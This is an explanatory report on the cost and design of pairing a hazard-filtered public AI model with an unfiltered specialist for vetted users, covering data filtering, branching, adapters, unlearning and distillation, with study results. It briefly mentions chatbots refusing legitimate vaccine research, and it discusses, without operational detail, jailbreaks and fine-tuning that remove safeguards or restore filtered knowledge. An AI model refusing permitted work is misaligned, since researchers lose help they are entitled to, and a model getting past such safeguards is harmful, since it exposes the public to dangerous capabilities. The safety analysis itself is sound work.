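# Building an unfiltered specialist model alongside a hazard-filtered public model

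## Why a developer would want two models, and three ways to make them

A hazard-filtered model is an AI model trained on data from which the developer has removed material on dangerous subjects, such as engineering viruses or writing software exploits. The developer hopes that a model that never learned this material cannot pass it on, however a user words the request. But virology and exploit development are dual-use knowledge, meaning the same facts help both people who make vaccines or repair software and people who want to do harm. So a developer may also want an unfiltered specialist model, a second version that has the removed knowledge and is available only to vetted users. Developers can produce such a pair in several ways, which differ in price, in the specialist's quality, and in how easily an outsider could turn the public version into the specialist one.

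In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes answering the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with reverse vaccinology, a way of designing vaccines from the pathogen's genome. The experience led the researcher to ask what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work meant to prevent disease.

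An anonymous member of the public who types the same questions may well be a student, but may also be someone like the users mentioned in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), who hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed five such cases.

A developer often can't tell these people apart by how they word a question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* starts from the problem that a system that judges only the content of a request will turn away some honest users and let some dangerous ones through. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applies the same idea in a test, which includes 149 prompts on dual-use research that a model should refuse for the general public and answer for verified researchers.

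### How knowledge gets into a model, and how a filter keeps it out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. It happens in stages, and the stage at which a developer removes or restores knowledge matters a lot.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model trains on a very large and varied body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. A model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, including most of what it knows about viruses.

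Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes more specialised text with general text. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics or coding, while keeping general ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and then on 50 billion in a mid-training phase that they call annealing.

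Post-training turns the base model into a product. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Fine-tuning is the broader term for training an existing model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and anyone else who has the weights can do it too. Further training by plain next-token prediction on a large body of new text is usually called continued pretraining.

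A data filter acts before all of this. In the simple version Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, a classifier (a small model that sorts text) scores each document for harmfulness. The developer drops every document above a chosen threshold and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless biology. To save compute, O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two steps. They kept any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which was most of them, and ran a classifier only on the rest. They also filtered the mid-training data, since a developer who skipped this could reintroduce the removed subject through scientific papers at that stage.

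Filters can also flag individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) do this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, because an otherwise useful article may contain a few hazardous sentences. They either keep the flagged tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker.

How well any of this works depends on knowing what to remove, which is poorly understood. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses meaningful risks, so developers make their best guess. A more basic problem is that a filter detects text about a subject, while the developer wants to prevent an ability. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may build the ability without containing the knowledge that the classifier is meant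 to detect.

### Absent knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Most current safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about enhancing a virus, or run classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that these layers do not change what the underlying model knows, so a determined user may still find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the defences. Post-hoc unlearning tries to remove the knowledge by further training a finished model. Experiments are needed to determine whether it erases the knowledge or only hides it. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

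A model whose virology knowledge is suppressed and a model that lacks it can look identical from the outside, because neither gives a useful answer to a virology question. The difference shows when somebody trains them further. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tests for it by fine-tuning each model on a small fixed sample from the removed field and recording the best result the model reaches. In the larger experiments, the sample is 512 sequences, or roughly half a million tokens. A small sample can bring back far more suppressed knowledge than it contains, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn the field from what the sample teaches.

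Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Somebody with the data and the computing power can still teach it the capability, though, and a filtered model can make use of a hazardous document that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool fetches. Filtering therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to get hazardous knowledge out of a model. A developer can build a specialist from a filtered base only because the missing capability can still be taught.

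### Three ways to make the pair, and the alternative to making it

The most direct way is to train two models separately, one on the filtered data and one on all the data. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard for access control, since the public model is not trained on the hazardous text and the specialist model learns it along with everything else. But training twice is expensive, and the cost grows with the number of dual-use fields. The set of these fields that a given version of a model has is its capability profile. A virology laboratory doesn't need exploit development, and a security firm doesn't need virology, so a careful developer may want several profiles, each requiring its own training run. With four fields that can each be present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, though few developers would want all of them.

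With model branching, the two models share most of that work. The developer trains one filtered base, copies it, and continues pretraining the copy on the removed data. The copy may get better at virology but worse at everything else. The standard remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing general text into the later training. The developer also has to decide whether to branch before or after post-training. If they branch before, each model needs its own post-training. If they branch after, the new data may weaken the behaviour that post-training produced. Tse and colleagues warn that even benign fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training.

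A cheaper kind of branching uses a LoRA adapter. The base weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. The specialist replaces a base weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than *W*. One copy of the base can then serve everybody, with the adapter attached for vetted users. Roland and colleagues question whether such a small addition can hold what a model would normally learn about a field in pretraining.

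The third way is to plan for two models from the start. The developer trains a single model on all the data but steers what it learns from hazardous text mainly into a removable module, a group of weights set aside for one field. The developer then deletes the module to make the public version and keeps it for the specialist. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) names this as the technique's advantage over filtering, which by itself yields only one model.

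A simpler alternative to all three methods is to put one unfiltered model behind refusals and classifiers, which the developer relaxes for users who have proved who they are. This avoids the extra training that two models require. A developer therefore has little reason to build two models unless it judges that such safeguards are too weak to keep hazardous knowledge from the public.

### What to measure

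Training compute is the total amount of calculation needed to produce every version, usually compared with that of one ordinary training run. Serving the models also takes hardware, since even a specialist with a few hundred users occupies its own chips unless it shares a base with the public model.

Testing capability parity takes two comparisons, and an experiment can easily include one and miss the other. On general tasks, the specialist should match the public model, since a vaccine researcher also needs help with statistics and code. In the hazardous field, it should match a model trained on unfiltered data from the start. The second comparison is more expensive because somebody has to train that unfiltered model. In earlier work, Black and colleagues fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 on the viral genomes that its developers had left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining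 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that this work lacks the second comparison, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering.

Two measures recur in this research. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *p* over a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss on virology papers therefore means the model predicts them better. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a set of four-option questions on knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Guessing would score about 25%.

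Small differences in loss can reflect large differences in training, so Roland and colleagues convert loss into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data and find the point in training when its loss matched that of the model under test. If that point came a fifth of the way through, the compute ratio is 0.2. A good specialist should score near 1 on virology and a good public model near 0. None of these numbers directly measures whether a model can help a laboratory plan an experiment.

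Tamper-resistance is how much data, compute and skill someone with a model's weights needs to restore knowledge removed from the model. Researchers measure it in at least two ways, and results from one are hard to convert into the other. One is to fix the attack and measure how much knowledge it restores. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* counts a filtered model as resistant if its WMDP score stays below that of the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous papers. The other is to fix the level of knowledge to be restored and measure the effort needed to reach it. Rathi and Radford do this by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to reach parity with an unfiltered model.

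This yardstick is tied to the first, because a developer turning a filtered base into a specialist does the same kind of work an attacker would. Rathi and Radford expect this work to be reasonably efficient for the developer and quite expensive for the adversary. That is plausible, since the developer already has the removed text, sorted and labelled, and owns the computers. Whether branching can be both cheap and safe depends on how wide this gap is in practice.

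### Open and closed weights

All of this matters most when the public model has open weights, which anyone can download. If the weights are closed, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users reach it through a website or an API. The developer can then watch for abuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. Outsiders can train the model further only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer sells one.

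Publishing the weights ends that control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, and that their safeguards are easier to remove. The download doesn't include a classifier that ran on the developer's server, and fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. A developer who wants to publish weights can therefore hardly rely on safeguards around an unfiltered model. It can release the hazard-filtered model and keep the specialist on its own servers, but then the protection depends almost entirely on how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge.

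How hard this is depends on who attempts it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. They add that the groups cannot be treated separately, because a single professional team can alter a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Looking back on *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had been too optimistic and called filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety.

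## The cost of training a frontier model twice

Training the two models separately should give the best specialist, but the usual objection is cost. Roland and colleagues and Anthropic both call it prohibitive at frontier scale, the scale of the largest and most capable models. Whether they are right depends on how much of a model's cost a second run would repeat and how many versions the developer wants.

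### What one run costs

Outsiders have to estimate training costs because the companies with the largest models mostly don't publish the details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose the number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their biggest systems.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is about $2 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price. With 100,000 of these chips, the training would take more than three months.

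The $490 million estimate is rough because Epoch based it on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Published estimates of the same run's carbon emissions also differ widely, with Epoch giving 150,000 tons and Stanford HAI giving 72,816. The cost is most safely read as "several hundred million dollars".

Costs were much lower a few years earlier. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that chips and staff had each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4. They calculated that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, now gives a factor of 3.5 a year.

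At that rate, a run like Grok 4's would have cost about $1.7 billion by mid-2026. But in *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive runs in Epoch's database up to July 2026, and the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Poleg uses 2023 dollars, which explains only a little of the gap. Perhaps nobody outside the companies knows enough about the newest runs to estimate their cost.

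### What a second run would repeat

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only part of a developer's spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share, counting both pretraining and post-training as the final run. The rest of the spending goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that other models write) and models that the company never releases.

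OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went on final training runs. The share was higher at two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets, at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

A second model can reuse nearly everything from the first except the final training run. The developer has already chosen the architecture, tuned the settings, collected the data and found most of the bugs. Most of the same staff can work on both models, so the developer doesn't need a second research team, though someone has to monitor the second run and check the result. In the older figures from Cottier and colleagues, as Epoch AI summarises them, research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model.

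If final runs take 10% of a developer's research compute, training a second version of every released model adds another 10%. Training four extra versions of each adds 40%, and training a version for each of the 16 combinations of four dual-use fields adds 150%. If final runs take as large a share of research compute as they do at MiniMax, one extra version adds 23% and four add 90%.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If final training runs took a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI, which is a guess, then training an extra version of every model would have cost about $400 million, or 4% of the company's spending. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared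 with $433 million in all of 2023.

"Prohibitive" therefore seems a fair description of the cost of 16 versions, but too strong for two. This conclusion is tentative because Denain and Wu have data on only three companies, and their OpenAI figure is from 2024. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

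For a company in a close race, the time a second run takes may matter more than the money. A second run on the scale of Grok 4 would tie up those 100,000 chips for another three months, which the developer could have spent training its next model.

### Formulas for several versions

Let *C* be the cost of pretraining one model, including any mid-training. If a developer trains *N* versions separately, each on its own selection of the data, pretraining costs

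*N* × *C*.

Model branching is cheaper because the versions share one filtered base. Pretraining cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A branch has as many weights as the base, so its extra training costs a fraction of *C* equal to the number of extra tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

Three quantities determine this fraction. Let *h* be the hazardous share of the original data, *k* the number of times the developer trains on it, and *r* the number of general tokens mixed in as rehearsal for each hazardous token. The hazardous text adds *h* · *k*, and rehearsal adds *r* times as much again. One base and one specialist together cost

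*C* + *h* · *k* · (1 + *r*) · *C*.

Suppose *h* is 0.25%, *k* is 3 and *r* is 2. The specialist then adds 0.0025 × 3 × 3 = 0.0225, or 2.25% of *C*, before post-training. If pretraining costs $490 million, that is about $11 million, and a second full pretraining run would cost about 44 times as much.

Covering several fields still takes far less training than separate runs. Suppose a developer wants all 16 combinations of four fields, each with the same 0.25% share. Each field appears in eight combinations, so the developer must add a field 32 times, at 2.25% of *C* each. Including the base, the total is 1.72*C*, compared with 16*C* for separate runs. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues propose avoid even this growth, and in their test with five profiles they gave a fivefold saving over separate training.

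The example depends heavily on *h*, however. The 0.25% comes from the same experiments, in which Roland and colleagues used about 40 million tokens for each dual-use field alongside 16 billion tokens of general text. They chose these proportions for an experiment, and a real filter might remove far more, particularly if its threshold is low enough to catch a lot of harmless biology. With *h* at 5%, the same branch costs 45% of a pretraining run, and with *h* above about 11%, it costs more than a second full run.

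The other two numbers are also uncertain until somebody trains a specialist. If the specialist starts to lose general ability, the developer has to raise *r*. Raising it to nine general tokens for every hazardous one increases the cost in the example to 7.5%. The formula gives the cost for any set of values, but the developer has to experiment to find out which values produce a good specialist.

### Post-training and testing

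These formulas leave out post-training, which is no longer a small addition. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a technology news digest, xAI used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, which no company had done before. In reinforcement learning the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A developer can reuse the tasks and grading software, but each version has to make its own attempts, so most of the compute is needed again for the second version.

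Let *P* be the cost of post-training one model. Two separate runs cost 2*C* + 2*P*. A developer who branches before post-training pays for one base model, one small addition and two rounds of post-training. The table uses the 2.25% example.

| | Post-training costs a tenth of pretraining | Post-training costs as much as pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.10*C* | 2.00*C* |
| Two separate runs | 2.20*C* | 4.00*C* |
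| One base and one branch | 1.22*C* | 3.02*C* |

Branching both models from a shared base saves 44% of the cost of two separate runs when post-training is cheap. The saving falls to 24% when post-training costs as much as pretraining, because the developer still pays for two full rounds of reinforcement learning.

A developer might avoid a second round of post-training by branching the specialist off after the first, though this risks damaging what post-training achieved. Alternatively, it could give the specialist a shorter round. A virology laboratory may not need a model trained on thousands of programming tasks, but it may need one that reasons well, and much of that ability now comes from reinforcement learning. There is little evidence on how much post-training a developer can cut. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how post-training would affect the separation of knowledge that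 adapters or modules create.

Each version also needs its own safety tests. For the public version, the developer has to check that the filter worked by trying to draw out the hazardous knowledge and trying to train it back in. The specialist version does have that knowledge, so the developer tests how it behaves, such as whether it refuses requests outside its user's field, and what somebody could do with a stolen account. Results for one version cover only part of what the developer needs to know about the other. With 16 versions, the testing might well become unmanageable before the computing did, because it is harder to hire expert testers than to rent chips.

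### Serving a model to a few users

Roland and colleagues point out that running separate models is inefficient when some of them get little use. To produce each token, a server's chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and they can use one read for many requests at the same time. A busy public model has many requests to share each read, but a specialist with a few hundred users often has only one or two, or none.

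The cost of running a second model is modest. The largest models with a published size have about a trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI. At one byte per weight, such a model fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would just about hold it. At $2 per chip-hour, running them all year costs about $280,000. A developer would also want a spare copy and room for busy periods, but even several times this amount is tiny next to the cost of training.

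The annual cost of $280,000 may look different when divided among the users. For 300 researchers, it comes to more than $900 each before they have asked anything, and the developer has to repeat the arrangement for every profile it offers. LoRA adapters avoid most of this expense because the specialist can run on the same chips as the public model. That is probably a better argument for adapters than the saving in training, which is small.

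### Keeping the specialist up to date

A specialist model that matches the public model in January may well be a generation behind by the summer, because developers release new models often. Stanford HAI counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba, though not all of these replaced an earlier flagship.

Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A six-month-old specialist would therefore be about 7 points behind the best score, which is more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

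The cost of catching up depends on what has changed. If the developer has only improved the post-training, it can apply the new post-training to the specialist's existing base. If it has trained a new base, it has to make the specialist again. With three new bases a year, separate runs cost an extra 3*C* a year, while branching costs an extra 0.07*C* in the example above, both before post-training. This recurring expense may be the strongest financial argument for branching. A developer might accept one expensive second run, but it would have to pay for another with every new generation, and each generation costs more than the last.

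A developer could reduce the cost by updating the specialist model less often. This would do little harm in some fields, such as virology, because the basic biology of a virus doesn't change from one year to the next. Security engineers would notice sooner, because they need to know about recently discovered weaknesses and may be defending systems against people who use the newest public models.

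### Parity, and when a smaller model is enough

Two models of the same size, trained in the same way on nearly the same data, should be about equally good at general tasks. In the example above, 99.75% of the text is identical. Roland and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 800 million weights, each on general text plus at most one of the four dual-use fields. On general text, their compute ratio averaged 0.99, almost level with a model trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues had already made a similar comparison at 6.9 billion weights, still far below the frontier.

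The second comparison that capability parity requires is trivial in the hazardous field, because the specialist is itself the unfiltered model. A developer that pays for a second training run doesn't have to wonder whether knowledge added late is as good as knowledge learned along with everything else.

Making the specialist smaller would save a lot of money, but it would no longer match the public model on general tasks. Developers usually train smaller models on less text, so a model with half as many weights might cost a quarter as much, and one with a tenth as many might cost a hundredth as much. A developer that could accept such a specialist would have little need to consider branching.

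Some evidence suggests that small models are good enough for many purposes. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability and cost one-sixth as much to use. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that trend continues, whatever a specialist model can do today will soon be cheap to provide.

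But models with similar benchmark scores may differ greatly on longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in 82% of attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes in only 36%. A smaller model may also gain less from the hazardous text, since Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed fields widened as the models grew.

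A smaller specialist is therefore most likely to be enough for short, easily checked work that depends more on knowing the field than on reasoning about it, such as looking up what is known about a viral protein or flagging familiar kinds of mistakes in code. It is less likely to be enough for planning a vaccine programme. A vetted user could also combine the two models, asking the small specialist for facts and giving its answers to the large public model to reason with. This might work quite well because a filtered model can use information in its prompt, but the user would have to know what to ask the specialist.

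### Training the unfiltered model first

A developer can also train the unfiltered model first, keep it as the specialist, and derive the public version from it by unlearning the hazardous knowledge. The specialist then has no gaps from filtering, but a little fine-tuning can often reverse the unlearning in the public version.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, with Korean standing in for the hazardous knowledge. They trained another model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model still relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

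They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. None of its weights came from a model trained on Korean.

This kind of copying is called distillation. A student model trains to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the next token. Lee and colleagues used it to make unlearning last. They used an existing unlearning method to suppress unwanted knowledge in a model, then distilled the result into a student that started with random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method requires labelling less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

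The student's resistance depends on how well unlearning worked on the teacher, though. In a second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher was less resistant.

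Training a student from random weights costs about as much as a second training run, which is what the developer hoped to avoid. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights before distillation repairs them. The student starts from

(1 − *α*) · *θ* + *α* · *β* · *N*,

where *θ* stands for the weights after unlearning, *N* for random noise (no longer the number of versions) and *β* for the strength of that noise. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old model is lost. In most of the experiments, distillation then continued until the student recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or had gone through the training data once. A higher *α* made the student more resistant and more expensive to repair. For the language task the relationship was roughly a straight line, while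 arithmetic needed an *α* of at least 0.55 before the resistance improved meaningfully.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The specialist and the public version would then take 1.6–1.8*C* together, compared with 2*C* for separate runs and 1.02*C* for branching in the example. This estimate may be too low, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and the teacher must also process the text in each distillation step. With a teacher of the same size, this adds roughly a third to the compute per step, which would use up most or all of the saving. Supporting several profiles would take still more compute, since each needs its own distillation.

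The results are also less impressive on realistic material. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. UNDO made the unlearning more resistant to every kind of retraining they tried. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they stopped distilling too early, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in the original pretraining. They expect developers with more compute would do better, but they did not test this.

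The reverse order makes most sense for a developer that already planned to distil its model. Companies often distil a model to get a smaller version that is cheaper to run, and unlearning the hazardous material first adds little to the cost. The vetted users then keep the large original, and the public gets the smaller copy. This suits the vaccine researcher, but a developer that wants to sell its best model to everybody would still have to pay for a full-sized public version.

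## Filtered and unfiltered twins at 6.9 billion parameters

Hardly anyone outside the large companies can compare two full training runs at the frontier, but a smaller comparison is public. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) several times, changing only the filter on its data, and released the weights of each version. Training one took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s, which would cost roughly $31,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

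One of the models was trained on all the data, so it is in effect an unfiltered specialist in biology. The others are hazard-filtered models. The difference between them is what a developer gains by training a second model.

### How the filter worked

The filter began with 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected for their coverage of knowledge close to weapons work. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from most of these papers, and then to check whether each term, taken alone, had anything to do with biological risk. They also dropped terms common across biology. The final list had 6,178 entries, ranging from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".

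Any document with two or more of these terms counted as suspicious. In a test, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to check the flagged documents. They used ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but does not generate it, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier processed long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk had more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

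The filter had two main versions. The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of all documents in pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier to review flagged documents in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of all documents.

Removing text could weaken a model simply by leaving it with less to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained the filtered models on the remaining data slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 500 billion tokens and then another 50 billion. For the weak filter's mid-training phase, they filled the gap with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. All the models used the same architecture, learning rate and other settings.

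The 500 billion tokens came from web pages. Half of the other 50 billion did too, and the rest were mostly scientific papers, instruction-following examples, and Wikipedia. The mixture had more science than usual because O'Brien and colleagues wanted the unfiltered twin to do well on WMDP. If it had done poorly, the filter would have had little knowledge to remove.

Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The amount of text the filter removes matters more to a developer planning a pair of models, because a branched specialist may have to train on that text later. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier in both phases and raised its threshold from about 1% to 50%, it removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If documents are a fair guide to tokens, the branching formula with three passes and two general tokens per hazardous one gives extra training equal to about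 8% of a pretraining run at that threshold, and 76% with the strong filter.

### What the unfiltered twin adds

WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess than a 25% chance score suggests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored their models on the remaining 868 questions. In a harder version, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question.

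| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
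| HellaSwag (plausible next event) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

On the 868 questions, the unfiltered twin scores 18 points above chance and the filtered ones score 9 or 10 above, so filtering removed about half of the measurable knowledge. When the models rate each option separately, filtering removed nearly all of it. The filtered twins' scores are too close to rank the two filters, since luck can easily move a score on 868 questions by a point or two.

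The filtered models lost very little elsewhere. The weak filter did not change the MMLU score, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model has a higher general average than its unfiltered twin, but almost all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, which seems to be an unstable test. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both models further on multiple-choice questions, the models' LAMBADA scores rose by 8 to 10 points.

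They gave the models this practice to rule out the possibility that the gap arose because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving the filtered model worse at exams. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions, and the gap stayed at about 10 points. The filtered model does seem to have learned less biology of this kind.

The unfiltered twin would still make a poor specialist. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set of questions, and used the rest of their compute for the filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but trained on far more text, scores 64.6% on the 868 questions where the unfiltered twin scores 43%. The 9-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered twins is good evidence that filtering works, but both are weak models, so we can't reliably use it to estimate how much a vaccine researcher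 would lose by using the filtered version of a much stronger model.

### How the gap changes with scale

Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so the researchers removed medical content from the training data instead and tried to keep the rest of biology.

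The main goal was to compare filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves scattered medical text in the data.

Filtering tokens requires a label for each one, and no large collection of text had such labels. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole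 phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running Gemma over all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a classifier with 224 million weights to label the data instead.

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a compute ratio of about 1/30 on medical text. Replacing medical tokens with blank markers lowered it to about 1/7,000. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

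The reason is that the two models improve at different rates. Suppose that with training compute *C*, the unfiltered model's medical loss falls in proportion to *C* to the power −*α*, and the filtered model's in proportion to *C* to the power −*β*. Rathi and Radford found that *β* is smaller than *α*. An unfiltered model then needs compute proportional to *C* to the power *β*/*α* to match the filtered one, so the compute ratio is proportional to

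*C* to the power (*β*/*α* − 1).

This exponent is negative, so the ratio keeps shrinking as *C* grows. More compute improves both models, but it improves the filtered one less on the removed subject.

The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the practical difference, because token filtering directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words, and loss measures how well it predicts them. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance on two of the exams but did only slightly worse on subjects outside biology and medicine. They also did badly when asked to write an answer. One model that had seen medical tokens without learning to predict them wrote that bullying, peer pressure and social media cause botulism.

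Medicine also takes up far more of the web than a narrow field such as enhancing viruses, so these ratios can't be assumed to hold for a real hazard filter. The direction of the trend is more useful. If it continues to frontier scale, the filtered public model becomes relatively safer, the unfiltered twin becomes more valuable to vetted users, and a specialist branched from a filtered base has more catching up to do. But it may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

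Rathi and Radford found that filtering became about ten times less effective when they delayed its start until 40% of the way through training. They ran this test for a different purpose, but it applies to a developer who might save money by training one model on everything, then splitting it in two and filtering only the public version's later data. If the twins are to share part of a run, that part has to be filtered.

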